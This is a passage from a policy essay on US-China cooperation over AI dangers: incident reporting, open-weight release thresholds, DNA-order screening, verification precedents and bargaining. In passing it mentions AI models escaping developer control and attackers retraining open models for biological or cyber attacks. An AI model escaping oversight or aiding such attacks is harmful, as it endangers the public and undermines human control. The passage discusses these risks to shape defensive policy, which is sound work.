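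Nobody can check that a country reports every incident. But a victim who later traces an attack can show that no warning was given, and a government that withholds reports can expect the other side to do the same. Deciding what to report is harder. Allison says the two sides define risk differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Party, so Chinese officials might want to include a chatbot that spreads forbidden political content. Bucknall and colleagues suggest first agreeing on a common definition, how large an incident must be to require a report, and who should receive the report. A list limited to attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids, and to models that escape their developers' control, would avoid the question of political content.

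Methods for testing AI models can be sensitive. A realistic test of whether a model can attack a power grid may require details of the grid. Testers also use techniques to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use them to improve its own models. Telling models to "think step by step" began as one of these techniques, and some developers have since built it into their products. A developer could also use a good test of a dangerous skill as a target for improving that skill in its models.

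Two rivals could still compare methods without exchanging their secret tests. Each could test the same public model, such as gpt-oss-120b, and publish a score for how much it helps a novice in biology. If the scores differed widely, the two sides would know they were measuring different things. The software that runs the tests is less sensitive than the tests themselves. Britain's institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, and an international network of such institutes has used it in a pilot exercise.

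A release threshold would be a promise not to publish the weights of certain models. It might cover any model that could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon after a skilled attacker retrained it. Bucknall and colleagues think protocols suit rivals best when they specify outcomes and let each country choose its own methods. Such an agreement would reveal little, because neither side would have to describe its training data or unreleased models.

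Open weights make such a promise unusually easy to check, because anyone can download the model. American testers could retrain it and measure the result without Beijing's permission, but by then nobody could recall the copies. To check before the weights are published, foreign testers would need a delay between the model's launch as a service and the release of its weights. Z.ai left two weeks with GLM-5.3, which would be a short time for testing, and testers who can reach a model only through the developer's service may not be able to retrain it as an attacker would.

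Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model an attacker used. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the sequences of dangerous organisms. The two countries could cooperate by both requiring this check and using similar lists of sequences. A complete list could help an attacker, so they might share only the entries for well-known pathogens, and each country could add others privately.

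Inspectors can check compliance by posing as customers. In a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them filled the order. If rules raised the share of suppliers that screen properly to 90 percent, 20 orders to suppliers chosen at random would still find at least one failure with probability

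1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent.

That is enough to show whether a country enforces its rule, but not to stop a patient attacker, who also needs only one careless supplier and can look for one in a third country. Even so, this proposal gives a rival less than the others do.

### A precedent for measuring together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty did not come into force until 1990, partly because Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each country measured the shock from a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which it could do without inspecting the bomb. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control.

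The experiment is a good precedent for comparing tests on a public AI model, since the two sides learned to trust a measurement without trusting each other. But an explosion's yield is a single physical quantity, and there is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. The treaty also took 16 years to come into force. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind closed ones, an AI threshold that took even two years to settle would come after the release of the models it was meant to cover.

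### Why cooperation might fail

The most obvious objection is that the Chinese state is one of the attackers. Anthropic attributed its 2025 espionage case to a group it believes Beijing sponsored. In a memo described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. Elly Rostoum sees little interest on either side in cooperating on cybersecurity, and says any force the two countries' mid-2010s deal to stop hacking each other may have had is "pretty much gone".

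A state that hacks can still want to keep its tools away from criminals, and an agreement between the United States and China on published weights would let both countries' spies keep their private models. The two governments cooperate against drug traffickers. China says their police have recently solved several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and have caught dozens of suspects. This argument for cooperation works well for biological weapons. It is weaker for hacking, because a government that deplores the crime may still get some benefit from it, since its spies are harder to identify when they use the same public tools as thousands of criminals.

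China also benefits from open models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for seven of the ten most used on OpenRouter in August, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall. Openness is part of China's diplomacy too. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council against letting safety measures become "instruments of denial of technology". A general limit on open weights would hurt Chinese companies far more than American ones, whose best models are mostly closed, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse it.

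Developers and users would lose less under a narrow limit. Businesses such as Airbnb don't need a model that can help with virology, and a developer could filter that material out of the training data and still publish the model. The limit would have to apply to OpenAI's gpt-oss and its successors as well as Alibaba's Qwen. China's draft export controls suggest that its government will restrict some AI technology when it sees a reason to.

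Anything that stays private is harder to verify. Methods for proving how much computing power a developer used are at an early stage, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and inspectors in a data center could learn about its security. A rival that helped build the inspection software might also hide a way to cheat in it. Developing that software in public, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would reduce this risk. For now, these problems are a reason to avoid agreements about what laboratories may train. They are a much weaker reason to avoid agreements about published weights and DNA orders, which outsiders can examine without entering a data center.

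The last objection is that China might use talks to gain time, since American laboratories might slow down while Chinese ones kept working. James Lewis expects Xi to seek concessions while giving up little, and says that China's past commitments have largely come to nothing. But a threshold for published weights would hardly slow American laboratories, since most of them publish no frontier weights. If anything, China has more reason to be suspicious, because the United States is ahead in closed models and would be asking China to give up part of its strategy. The greater risk for Washington is that, while waiting for an agreement, it would put off work that doesn't need one, such as repairing software and screening DNA. An agreement with an expiry date and a public test after each major release would limit what either side could gain by stalling.

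### Safeguards as a bargaining position

Trump wants to avoid binding arrangements. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Hours later, standing next to him, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Bessent thinks America's technological lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But a lead in closed models doesn't protect a small company from someone running a Chinese model that is already good enough to attack it.

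American filters would give the United States little leverage if it tried to trade its own restraint for China's. If Washington threatened to have the filters removed unless China restrained its developers, Beijing could doubt the threat, because criminals would use the unfiltered models against Americans too. Beijing has also asked for something else, with looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. The Commerce Department tightened those controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, including for Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad. Chips do give the United States leverage, but selling them to China would reduce the American lead much more than US safety rules do.

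In an assurance game, safeguards can also help by making the other side more confident that its rival will show restraint. With H at 4 in the table, Beijing would publish if it put the chance of American restraint at 50 percent, but hold back if it put the chance at 70 percent. Emily Otto, another contributor to the Center for European Policy Analysis's comments, thinks both countries have an interest in keeping AI under control. She thinks the United States should lead by example and forbid its laboratories to automate their research completely.

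Setting an example works only if the other side believes it. Some Soviet scientists, for instance, doubted that America had given up biological weapons after 1969. Safeguards that outsiders can check are therefore worth more in a negotiation than private promises. An audit under the White House Accord would help if the company published enough of it. So would a published test of what an attacker could do with an open-weight model, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. American plans to compete with Qwen by publishing stronger models would reduce Beijing's confidence unless the models came with similar tests.

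Restrictions that apply only to foreigners have the opposite effect. When Washington cut foreign nationals off from Fable and Mythos in June, it gave other governments reason to suspect that "safety" meant denying them the technology, which is Pakistan's complaint. A filter that refuses the same request from American and Chinese users doesn't support that complaint.

Waiting could make a deal easier or harder to reach. In July, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, although government testers still put it at months that summer. If the lead does shrink, Washington will have less to offer and Beijing will have less reason to accept American terms. But Chinese laboratories would then be publishing models as dangerous as the best American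 ones, and Chinese hospitals and banks would be exposed to them from the day of release.
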